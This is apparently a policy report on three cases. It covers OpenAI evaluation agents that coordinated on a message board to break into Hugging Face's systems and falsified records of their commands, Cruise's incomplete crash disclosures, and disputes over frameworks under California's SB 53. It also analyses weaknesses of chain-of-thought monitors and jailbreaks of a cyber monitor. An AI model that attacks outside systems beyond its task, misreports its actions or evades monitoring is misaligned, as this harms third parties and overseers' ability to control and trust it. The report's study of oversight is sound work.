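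The two reports also conflict over the records of the agents' actions. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its set, in which agents had falsified what a command did or returned. All the cases it found were obvious, small-scale tests of the technique. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it had observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both can be right if the monitors read records other than the transcripts METR received, but neither report explains the discrepancy. If OpenAI is wrong, some of its monitors may be reading records that an agent can change.

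OpenAI also quotes agents that refused to join the attack, but METR found that such refusals were rare. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in, even though agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

Both reports attribute much of the behaviour to impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. OpenAI, which alone could examine the models' training, found that cheating by probing the surrounding systems had become more common during one training run, and that the training had sometimes rewarded it.

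### A new claim about monitoring

OpenAI's response relies heavily on chain-of-thought monitoring, in which one AI system reviews the reasoning another writes out as it works, along with its actions, and flags signs of misconduct. OpenAI claims in both of its August documents that if the current monitor had been running in July, it would have detected the agents' early moves and alerted security staff over a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The outside investigators did not examine this new safeguard claim.

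The claim is plausible. OpenAI reports that in tests on past records its monitors were very effective at flagging activity related to the incident. The agents were also frank in their reasoning. One wrote that an attack on outside infrastructure was "outside intended scope" and continued anyway, and METR's search found no agent planning to disguise its reasoning from the grader. More than three days passed between the agents' return to the internet on July 8 and the first theft of secrets from Hugging Face's servers, so the claim could hold even if the monitor had missed the first two days.

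But OpenAI didn't publish a detection rate, a false alarm rate or a time for the first alert. It also wrote that it had used hindsight from the investigation to make its monitor better at recognising this kind of behaviour in old records. If the deployed monitor includes those improvements, OpenAI tested it on the same incident used to improve it. A good result would then show that the monitor can recognise the July attack, but would be much weaker evidence that it can recognise an attack that unfolds differently.

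An incident with hundreds of participants is also easy to detect. More than 50 agents were using the main message board within a few hours of its first message. A monitor with only a 10% chance of catching each agent, independently of the others, would have had a 99.5% chance of flagging at least one of the first 50. The same monitor would miss a lone agent 90% of the time. Even an accurate claim about July therefore doesn't show how well the monitor would detect a single agent.

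An alert also doesn't guarantee that anybody will act. Responders had received one on June 27, correctly identified its source and let the run continue. OpenAI has since told its responders to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule addresses the June mistake, but it will be hard to sustain if false alerts are common. If the monitor wrongly raised a severe alert in one of every 1,000 harmless runs, staff would get 50 false alerts in a week with 50,000 harmless runs, or about seven a day, and might start to assume that the next one was false too.

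Outsiders could test the claim without waiting for another attack. OpenAI could give them a fixed version of the monitor and the July records in the order the agents produced them. They would then report when the first severe alert came and how many false severe alerts the monitor raised on ordinary work. Running the version that existed before July on the same records would show how much of the success came from hindsight. At the time, OpenAI was using that version on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations.

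A harder test would use misconduct that the monitor's builders had never seen, including misconduct by agents working alone and by agents instructed to hide what they were doing. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents had interfered with monitoring, so it is especially important to test the monitor against agents that work against it. Testers should also send the responders realistic alerts without warning and record how often the responders pause the run.

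OpenAI similarly says that, in preliminary experiments, the instructions and software surrounding its commercial products cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by more than a factor of 100. METR thought the missing classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, although this was outside its remit. As a rough illustration, a hundredfold reduction would have left seven of the 700 attackers, and one agent had been enough to find the credentials. The result also offers little reassurance about internal tests in which OpenAI deliberately leaves these safeguards out.

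### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, used the same phrase in Planned Obsolescence and added that it might be the last one we get.

By July 20 OpenAI had blocked ExploitGym completely, and on July 25 it stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it. In August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for deployment. On August 26 its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it checked its safeguards on smaller runs. The company said this had caused significant costs and delays. The pause is therefore better evidence of a change in priorities than a promise would be, though OpenAI alone decided on it and could end it.

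OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For models in the class of Astra, its next model at the time, it requires this monitoring for all tool use. OpenAI has also put more barriers between high-risk work and the internet. It is developing a way to shut down an evaluation automatically if nobody answers an alert, and is drawing up rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

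In September, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before large training runs continue. On July 7, staff had restarted the tests after repairing the flaws they had found. For a safety case for that restart, they would have had to argue, with evidence, that the agents could not reach the internet by any other route, or that somebody would notice and stop them if they did. The first argument would have been wrong, and a reviewer who knew about the June 27 alert would have had good reason to doubt the second. But the leaders responsible for the response in early July did not know about the message board, so a safety case based on what they knew could have omitted it.

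## Cruise: a driverless-car permit lost after an incomplete account of a crash

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco until October 2023. On October 2, one of its cars ran over a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove about 20 feet with her underneath. When Cruise first briefed its regulators, it did not mention that the car had moved again after stopping. California suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after the crash. The case is older than those of 2026 and concerns cars rather than general-purpose AI. Unlike most AI developers, Cruise already needed a permit that the state could withdraw and had to report its crashes to the federal government.

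### Permits and a planned expansion

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing self-driving cars with a safety driver, testing them without one, and deploying them. Cruise held all three. The DMV can suspend a permit immediately if it finds an unreasonable risk to the public. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services, has overlapping authority. In *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), San Francisco's city attorney recalled that the city had asked the CPUC to set safety requirements before letting the companies expand.

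General Motors had told investors that Cruise would deliver its service as soon as possible, but that safety would "continue to be the gating metric". The law firm Quinn Emanuel quotes this promise in its report on the crash's aftermath, which Cruise (2024) filed with the CPUC. The DMV's director happened to be due at Cruise's offices on October 3 to discuss a larger fleet in San Francisco, so Cruise had to explain the worst accident in its history to a regulator whose support it wanted.

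### A safeguard that did harm

At about 9:30 p.m. on October 2, a Nissan with a human driver struck a woman who had entered a crosswalk against a red light, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then pulled forward with her trapped underneath, reaching 7 miles per hour, according to the suspension order from the California DMV (2023). The police judged the Nissan's driver, who fled, most at fault.

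The car's second movement was meant as a safeguard. California requires a driverless car to be able to bring itself to a low-risk stop, and after a minor collision Cruise's cars did this by pulling out of traffic, traveling up to 100 feet, or one block, to find a safe place. Cruise later explained that in this crash the car had mistaken a frontal collision for a side impact, so it pulled over when it should have stayed where it was.

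### What Cruise knew and what it told the press

Early news reports blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan. Cruise had a 14-second video that showed otherwise, and its managers spent much of the night trying to correct the story. Shortly after midnight, the press team drafted a line telling reporters that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". According to Quinn Emanuel, the team did not yet know that this was wrong.

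At 3:45 a.m. a Cruise director told the 77 people in an internal channel that the car had moved on after the impact, apparently with the pedestrian underneath. More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. meeting where this was discussed, and senior leaders discussed it at 6:45. They considered correcting the company's public statement but decided not to. One participant recalled a fear that Cruise would lose credibility if it edited the statement. Another employee described the leaders as "leaning towards not sharing unless we're backed into a corner".

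The press team kept giving reporters the "complete stop" claim well into the afternoon, with a video that ended at the moment of impact. The claim had begun as a mistake, but by then Cruise had evidence that it was false. CNBC and ABC News were among the outlets that published it. On October 5 a Forbes reporter asked Cruise whether the car had dragged the woman, as a local politician had told him. Cruise chose not to respond, and Forbes published the politician's account the next day.

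Cruise's engineers also asked on October 3 whether the company should take its cars off the road until a repair was ready. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify this, and Vogt reportedly called the accident an "edge case". By Cruise's count it was the first injury to a pedestrian in over five million miles. With 95% confidence, that record rules out only rates above about one such injury per million miles.

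Miles were also the wrong denominator for judging this safeguard, which operates only after a collision. The relevant rate was how often a Cruise car would respond correctly with an injured person lying in front of it or underneath. By Cruise's own count, this crash may have been the safeguard's first real test, which the car failed.

### Five briefings in one day

That morning, Cruise obtained a fuller recording, 45 seconds long and from nine cameras, that showed the dragging. Its staff planned to play it for officials and let "the video speak for itself", then wait for questions.

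| Time on October 3 | Officials | What Cruise presented | What they learned of the dragging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:05 a.m. | Mayor's office | The full video, with connection problems | No discussion of it |
| 10:30 a.m. | National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency | The full video, which broke off before the second movement | Nothing in the meeting; Cruise sent the video at 1:40 p.m. |
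| 11:30 a.m. | DMV and highway patrol | Disputed | They left without realising it had happened |
| About 12:30 p.m. | CPUC | A phone call without video | Nothing until October 19 |
| 3:30 p.m. | City transport agency, police and fire department | The full video, without problems | They noticed it and asked about it |

Before its meeting with Cruise, NHTSA had asked in writing about the car's movements after the impact. Cruise's team had prepared for the question, and a deputy general counsel considered the second movement the "biggest issue candidly", according to the team's notes. Then the presenter's home internet connection failed. The officials did not see the second movement, so they did not ask about it, and nobody from Cruise brought it up.

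The officials did ask whether Cruise's remote staff could detect a trapped pedestrian, and whether the car's sensors could. According to the notes, a Cruise director answered yes to both. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California later wrote in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that the car had pulled over because its detection system had not detected the woman. The director may have meant that the sensors would register an obstruction, since Vogt reportedly said that interference with a tire finally stopped the car. Even so, his answer made the sensors sound more capable than they had been the night before.

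The DMV maintains that the video it saw ended at the car's first stop. All but one of the Cruise employees present told Quinn Emanuel they had shown the full version, and an examination of the presenter's computer was inconclusive. When Cruise showed the DMV a different recording on October 13, an official reportedly asked what had happened to the nine-camera view, which suggests Cruise had at least opened the right file on October 3. But the connection had faltered in the October 3 meeting too, and some Cruise staff recalled officials looking away in shock, so the DMV may have missed the end.

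When the video played properly at the afternoon meeting, city officials asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath, and had Cruise replay it as many as half a dozen times. A Cruise employee who had not seen it before compared the moment to a "jolt of lightning". Officials would probably have reacted in much the same way if they had watched the same images in the morning.

The DMV had no written account of the crash to consult. Companies use a DMV form to report crashes, but Cruise took the form to cover only cars operating under a testing permit, and this car was operating under the deployment permit. If Cruise read the rule correctly, a company had to tell the DMV less about a crash once it had permission to carry the public.

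### The suspension

The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency. The DMV requested the full video on October 10 and received it on October 13. On October 24 it suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless-testing permits with immediate effect, though Cruise could still test cars with safety drivers.

The DMV gave two main reasons in its order. The car's behaviour suggested that Cruise's vehicles might not respond safely after hitting a pedestrian, and Cruise's omission had made it harder for the department to judge whether they were safe. In its public *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), the department also cited a rule that lets it act when a manufacturer has misrepresented safety information.

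The suspension had no end date. Cruise could demand a hearing, but its cars would stay off the road in the meantime. To get the permits back, it had to find the cause of the accident, show that it had tested its repairs and explain why it had not shared complete data at first. In the Grok investigations, by contrast, the service continues while regulators try to prove a breach.

Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound", which implies that Cruise would have kept its permits if it had been candid. Some evidence supports this. After a tense meeting on October 16, a DMV official still spoke of closing the case and then moving on to Cruise's expansion. A week later, a contact in the governor's office told a Cruise consultant that the DMV was angry because it did not believe it had seen the full video.

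But the DMV's first reason for suspending the permits concerned the car, and it would have applied even if Cruise had described everything on October 3. In that case, the department might have suspended them three weeks earlier. If so, the omission gave Cruise three more weeks of operation but led to the later penalties.

### From a crash report to a recall

NHTSA did not issue Cruise's permits. Its influence comes from investigating defects, which can lead to recalls. It relies partly on crash reports that companies must file under a 2021 standing order. NHTSA's *Consent Order* with Cruise describes the version of that order in force at the time of the crash. The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* replaced that version on June 16, 2025, and NHTSA summarised the changes in a 2026 notice.

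| | October 2023 | Since June 16, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Named makers and operators of cars with automated driving or with driver assistance that a person must supervise | The same groups, but two companies need not report the same crash unless they have different information |
| What triggers a report on a driverless car | A crash causing injury or property damage, with the system in use within the previous 30 seconds | Less severe crashes count only above a threshold of property damage |
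| First deadline | One day after the company learns of the crash | Five days for the most severe crashes; monthly for others |
| Updates | On the tenth day, and in the month after any important new information | None at fixed intervals if the company has nothing new |

If reports or complaints suggest a defect, NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation. It then either closes the case or begins an engineering analysis to decide whether to seek a recall. A company can also recall its product earlier on its own initiative.

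Cruise filed its first report on October 3, and on October 16 NHTSA opened an evaluation of how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians. Cruise paused all its driverless services in late October and filed a recall covering 950 vehicles on November 2. The remedy was new software, which Cruise promised to install before resuming driverless operations. Cruise said that with this software, the car would have stayed still on October 2.

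The written crash report contributed little to this outcome. The form asked for details from before, during and after the crash, but the paralegal who drafted the answer did not know about the dragging. He sent the draft to three colleagues for approval. One was the deputy general counsel, whose concern about the second movement appears in that morning's notes. They changed some of the wording, but nobody discussed adding the dragging.

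For the ten-day report, the paralegal asked colleagues for updates on the incident and on the pedestrian's condition. One replied that he had no updates, referring only to her condition, and Cruise told NHTSA that there was nothing new. Cruise first included the dragging in a report on November 3, after General Motors had pressed for a fuller account.

NHTSA's staff had learned of it from the video, which they had requested separately. Cruise had reported only two of the four incidents behind the evaluation, and the agency learned of the other two from social media. A reporting rule therefore helped most when the agency could also get raw evidence and look beyond the company's filings.

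### Carelessness or intent

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, a lack of coordination, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and a basic misunderstanding of Cruise's obligations to them. When NHTSA was about to open its evaluation, for example, Cruise's staff prepared to question the agency's motives and to complain that such investigations are "punitive". Quinn Emanuel also found that Cruise had been so focused on proving the Nissan was at fault that it neglected the rest of the accident. But the firm concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators.

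Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. But it was working for Cruise and General Motors, and it did not interview any of the regulators who said Cruise had misled them. Several people who had been at the scene or had followed the accident remotely declined to talk or did not respond, some after losing their jobs.

The firm published evidence both for and against the view that Cruise meant to hide the dragging. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video about an hour before filing the incomplete report, which suggests it was not trying to hide the dragging from the agency. However, one interviewee had heard second-hand that a participant in the DMV meeting said afterwards, "we dodged a bullet", and others reported similar remarks. If these remarks expressed relief that officials had not noticed the dragging, the employees who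 made them understood that it mattered.

Federal prosecutors went further than Quinn Emanuel. In November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record to NHTSA "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California does not dispute that Cruise tried to show the full video and sent it the same day. Its case is based on the written report, which Cruise had still not corrected ten days after the crash.

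A company's admission against its own interest is stronger evidence than a finding by its own lawyers. But Cruise made this admission in a deal that let it avoid a trial, so no court tested whether it had the intent it admitted to. An intent to "influence" an investigation is also broader than an intent to conceal.

Luu, an engineer outside Cruise who summarised the Quinn Emanuel report, considers the company's conduct normal for the technology industry and probably more open than that of most large technology companies. He attributes the report's severity to the different culture of safety-critical industries. This is one person's impression, but if he is right, a technology company that moves into a regulated field may break that field's rules by behaving as it always has.

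### Fines and the cost of the permit

| Date | Authority | Consequence for Cruise |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | DMV | Suspension of both driverless permits |
| January 2024 | CPUC | Cruise offered to pay $75,000 to settle |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million penalty and at least two years of closer oversight |
| November 2024 | Federal prosecutors | $500,000 fine and a three-year agreement, with prosecution if Cruise breaks it |

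Fortune (2024) reported that the CPUC's fine could have reached $1.5 million. The two federal fines, which are certain, total $2 million, so the three authorities' fines would have come to $3.5 million at most.

General Motors reported that Cruise lost $435 million in the third quarter of 2024, with its fleet still out of service. At that rate, Cruise lost as much as both federal fines combined about every ten hours. The suspension did not cause the whole loss, because developing driverless cars is expensive whether or not they carry passengers. But it forced Cruise to shelve its expansion plans. Large job cuts followed, and senior managers left. In the incentive model described earlier, nearly all of the loss *C* would come from losing the permit, not from the fines.

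The DMV also acted faster, suspending the permit about three weeks after the crash, while the federal penalties took roughly a year. The DMV could suspend the permit without proving that anyone at Cruise had meant to deceive it.

NHTSA's penalty gave the agency information it had lacked. Under the consent order, Cruise had to report every 90 days on software updates, known traffic violations and the miles its cars had driven in each zip code. It also had to name the safety benchmarks it would need to meet before expanding, and those that would require it to cut back. NHTSA could extend these requirements for a third year.

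### What the crash reports leave out

*NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis by the law firm Sidley, finds that the 2025 amendment "significantly eases" some duties but leaves the basic structure unchanged. A company in Cruise's position would now have five days to file. The extra time may help companies describe complicated crashes properly, although Cruise had the missing facts within hours.

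Companies with nothing to add no longer have to file a second report on the tenth day, which saves paperwork. But NHTSA penalised Cruise partly for its ten-day report, and a company that wrongly thought it had nothing to add might now file no second report for the agency to challenge.

The reports also don't allow a fair comparison between companies, because they count crashes without a consistent measure of miles driven. A company with 50 crashes in one million miles would look safer by crash count than one with 100 crashes in ten million, though its crash rate is five times as high. NHTSA warns that its charts may count some crashes twice when it cannot match several reports to the same crash.

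How much a report contains depends on the company that writes it. When Cruise reviewed its older reports for the consent order, it found four more that needed extra detail, all on low-speed crashes without severe injuries. NHTSA can demand such a review, but the public often has only the published version. In *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, the advocacy group Consumer Reports objected in 2026 that companies may still redact details that could be critical. If a company redacts its description of a crash, nobody outside the agency can check whether the company left out something like the 20-foot dragging in San Francisco.

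## Published safety frameworks and California's SB 53

California could stop Cruise by suspending its permits, but it doesn't require permits for general-purpose AI models. Since January 1, 2026, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required the largest developers of these models to publish a safety framework and follow it, though each developer decides how strict its framework is.

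### What the Act requires

The Act covers "frontier developers", which have trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as reproduced by Public.law, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The developer is therefore legally required to follow the framework it publishes. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside testing and the risks of using models inside the company, but the Act sets no minimum standard for any of them.

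| Duty | Who has it | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework and follow it | Large developers | The developer chooses the rules |
| Review the framework every year, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days | Large developers | The change may weaken the rules |
| Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers; large ones must summarise their risk assessments and the results | A system card is enough if it contains the required information |
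| Send the state summaries of risk assessments on internal use, normally every three months | Large developers | The public has no right to see them |
| Make no "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or its management | All frontier developers; for large ones the ban also covers statements about following their frameworks | Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were also reasonable |

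A statement must meet both parts of the exemption in the last row. A team that ran ten tests and published the best result might sincerely believe its claim, but a court would still have to decide whether that belief was reasonable.

SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online archive's copy of the Act, a single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. X's announcements about Grok's images therefore fell outside the rule on false statements, however misleading. A claim about stopping hackers who direct a model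 step by step may also fall outside it.

The Act also excludes information that the public can already get in similar form, but only if it is available from "a source other than a foundation model". After Amazon's finding about Fable 5, Anthropic argued that rival AI models gave the same answers. That alone would not be enough for a developer to use this exclusion.

A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it breaks its own framework, makes a prohibited statement, or fails to publish a required document or report an incident as required. For the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalty section covers only large developers, so a smaller one that breaks the rule on false statements doesn't face this penalty. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, amendments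 to the bill added the good-faith exemption and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million.

Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), a law-firm summary in National Law Review, notes that the Act gives private parties no right to sue over noncompliance, though employees who work on the risk of critical incidents can sue if their employer punishes them for reporting a danger or a violation. This protection matters because much of the evidence that a company has violated its framework is inside the company. Nobody can use the Act to delay a release or withdraw a model.

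### GPT-5.3-Codex and a disputed condition

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a High model as one that removes existing obstacles to large-scale hacking, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target.

The framework required OpenAI to have safeguards against misuse before releasing such a model, and safeguards against misalignment (a model's pursuit of aims that nobody gave it) before "large-scale internal deployment". The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies' promises, alleged that OpenAI broke SB 53 by going ahead without the misalignment safeguards.

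OpenAI had already responded in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the company had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that a spokesperson added that the model had not shown such autonomy in substitute tests and that internal experts had confirmed this.

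The rule itself contains no such condition. OpenAI used the words "in conjunction with" in the neighbouring column of the same table, where it described its fear that an autonomous model might get around the company's sandboxes and monitoring. Taken literally, the rule covered every High model in large-scale internal use. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, wrote that after reading the documents, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

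The layout gives some support to OpenAI's reading. The rules appear under the heading "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", and the only listed cyber risk that misalignment safeguards would clearly address is the one involving autonomy. Another passage could support either side. Among its possible responses to long-range autonomy, OpenAI promises a report on misalignment safeguards "if a model has High or Critical capabilities", which could mean every High model or only the autonomous ones.

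Even OpenAI's reading required deciding whether the model was autonomous, and for that decision OpenAI reversed the burden of proof it had used for cybersecurity. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but treated long-range autonomy as absent because it had no evidence of it, while admitting that it lacked robust tests. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks on its own.

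The interpretation was decisive because OpenAI conceded that its existing internal monitoring would not have been adequate for a report on safeguards against internal risks. The monitoring checked the model's work only after it was done, so it could not prevent harm. If the rule applied, OpenAI had probably broken it. The good-faith exemption would not excuse this, because it covers statements and not failures to follow a framework.

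The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The attack on Hugging Face in July was the kind of danger misalignment safeguards are meant to guard against. However, it involved later models, and the February rule might not have counted a test as large-scale deployment.

The same system card reports that hired attackers found six complete universal jailbreaks of the AI monitor that blocks harmful cybersecurity work in 1,375 hours, or one every 229 hours. The British AI Security Institute developed one in about ten hours. It worked on 78% of a set of prohibited requests when the Institute's testers could try each up to 200 times. OpenAI still judged the risk "sufficiently minimized", partly because it expected that such jailbreaks would be hard to find and that it would detect the people using them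 and repair the weaknesses quickly.

The institute's result counts against the first of these reasons. OpenAI published the number of hours, so readers can judge this for themselves. SB 53 requires a summary of such results when they are part of an assessment of catastrophic risk under the framework, but it doesn't require the results to be good. OpenAI might have been as open without the law, since it published system cards before the law took effect.

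### GPT-6 Astra and the missing risk tiers

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and named it as its framework under SB 53. OpenAI says it applies relevant parts of the company's existing approach to particular regulatory obligations. A practical reason for a second document was that the Preparedness Framework deals with harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars, while the Act's threshold is more than 50 people or $1 billion. The new framework also serves as OpenAI's public summary for the European Union's code of practice on general-purpose AI.

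OpenAI's safety framework covers four categories of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI wrote that it estimates such risks "where appropriate and practicable using risk tiers", which run from one to three. In September, the Midas Project complained that OpenAI had published no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself or GPT-6 Astra (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

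OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and had rated Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity.

The omission matters more for some categories than for others. For cyberattacks, tier 3 is described in nearly the same words as the Critical level in the Preparedness Framework, so a reader can translate one rating into the other. The higher tiers for biological and chemical weapons match the older levels just as closely. For harmful manipulation, the new framework doesn't define any tiers, so OpenAI had none to assign.

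The older framework has no equivalent to loss of control, though its self-improvement category overlaps with it somewhat. The July attack had made loss of control the most urgent danger. A model reaches tier 2 if it performs roughly like a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade many kinds of tests and monitoring. It reaches tier 3 if it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and even close monitoring cannot reliably rule out that it is evading human control.

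According to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian summary of the complaint, the documents published with Astra discuss human control and describe real-time monitoring for misaligned behaviour. The Midas Project argues that without a tier, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether those safeguards are the ones its framework requires. This might be hard to tell even with a tier, because OpenAI's chapter on safety mitigations commits the company only to "appropriate" measures and does not list which ones go with which tier.

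OpenAI could cite the phrase "where appropriate and practicable" in its defense, or point out that it called most of the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory". It would then have to explain why an assessment was inappropriate or impracticable for its most capable model, less than two months after its agents had escaped a test. If OpenAI did make the assessment, SB 53 required it to summarize the result in the model report. The Act doesn't mention tiers, so a summary in ordinary words might be enough.

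If the allegation is correct, the maximum penalty depends on how a court counts violations, because the Act does not define how to count them. Counting each of the three releases as one violation could bring a penalty of up to $3 million. If each missing tier counts separately, three releases with three categories that have defined tiers make nine violations, and the maximum rises to $9 million.

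The Midas Project worked from published documents and could not see whether OpenAI had assigned tiers privately, but the attorney general can demand internal records. In early October, the California Attorney General's press release *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) described a subpoena to OpenAI about cybersecurity incidents and risks, including the attack on Hugging Face. In it, the office also says it is monitoring the industry's compliance with California law more broadly, but does not mention either of the Midas Project's complaints. The state later sued OpenAI, and the title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cited California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

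### Reading a rule narrowly

A developer can avoid admitting that it broke a promise by deciding that the promise didn't apply. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher accuses several companies of doing this. She is a vice-president of the Midas Project, so she writes as a critic.

One of her examples is xAI, which published a framework in August 2025 with an unusually precise rule. The company would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the threshold did not apply because it had designed the model for coding.

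This argument has some merit, because a programmer can often run code to see whether it works, while someone who asks a chatbot for advice may have no way to check the answer. But coding models also act on a computer, and one that misreports its actions may be more dangerous than a dishonest chatbot, as Gallagher argues. If xAI thought the threshold was unsuitable for coding models, it could have written that exception into the rule a week earlier.

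xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%, just inside the limit. A difference of one point means little on such a test. With 1,000 questions, for example, a model that really lied 51% of the time would score below 50% about a quarter of the time by chance.

Grok Code Fast 1 came out before SB 53 took effect, but a dispute about Google arose afterwards. On February 12, 2026, Google updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". A spokesperson told the Midas Project that the existing evaluations applied because the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later added that Google had done further safety tests.

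A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model since the update. If she is right, users had a new model for seven days while Google relied on the evaluation of the previous one. Her account doesn't prove this, though, and if Google did run the additional tests, it may only have failed to publish the results.

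### Rewriting the rule

Anthropic changed its commitments more openly. Under its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, the company had promised to put particular safeguards in place or pause development if a model reached a certain level of dangerous capability. In February 2026 it published a third version of the policy without the pledge to pause.

Anthropic gave competition as one reason. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". If Anthropic had paused while its rivals continued, it would have lost business without necessarily making the world safer.

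Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason for dropping the pledge to pause, saying the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Anyone at Anthropic who found that a model had crossed a threshold might have forced the company into a ruinous delay. Karnofsky does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. Still, a pledge to pause can reward dishonesty, as a strict regulator can. Without the pledge, the company has less reason to be dishonest, but an honest finding of danger also has less effect on what it does.

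SB 53 did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause, because the pledge was in its voluntary policy and not in the framework that the law required it to follow. By Gallagher's account, Anthropic had published that separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, shortly before the Act took effect. It is shorter than the voluntary policy and defines tiers of risk, but attaches no binding safeguards to them.

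Even if the pledge had been in the binding framework, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Act leaves it to the public to judge the justification.

SB 53 bans developers from making misleading statements about their "management of catastrophic risk", wherever they make them. A company could therefore violate the Act by claiming to follow its voluntary policy while secretly breaking it, even though breaking the policy is not itself a violation.

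### Does the law reward vague frameworks?

The xAI case shows how a precise promise can disadvantage the developer that makes it. Anyone could compare 71.9% with 50% and see the problem. If xAI had promised only to keep its models "appropriately honest", critics would have had no number to quote. Under SB 53, a precise promise also carries a legal risk, because a developer can be penalised for breaking a clear rule of its own but not for writing a weak one.

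OpenAI's two frameworks differ in much the way this reasoning predicts:

| | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Named as the framework under SB 53 | No | Yes |
| Model that can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Security controls, plus safeguards against misuse and misalignment, each to a "High" standard | "Appropriate" safeguards, suited to the model and its use |
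| Model that can attack many hardened systems on its own | No further development until OpenAI has specified sufficient safeguards | No deployment while the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels" |

February's complaint would have been much harder to bring under the second document, because its chapter on safeguards does not require a High model to have protection against misalignment. So OpenAI and Anthropic have both put their more specific promises in one document and their legal obligations in another.

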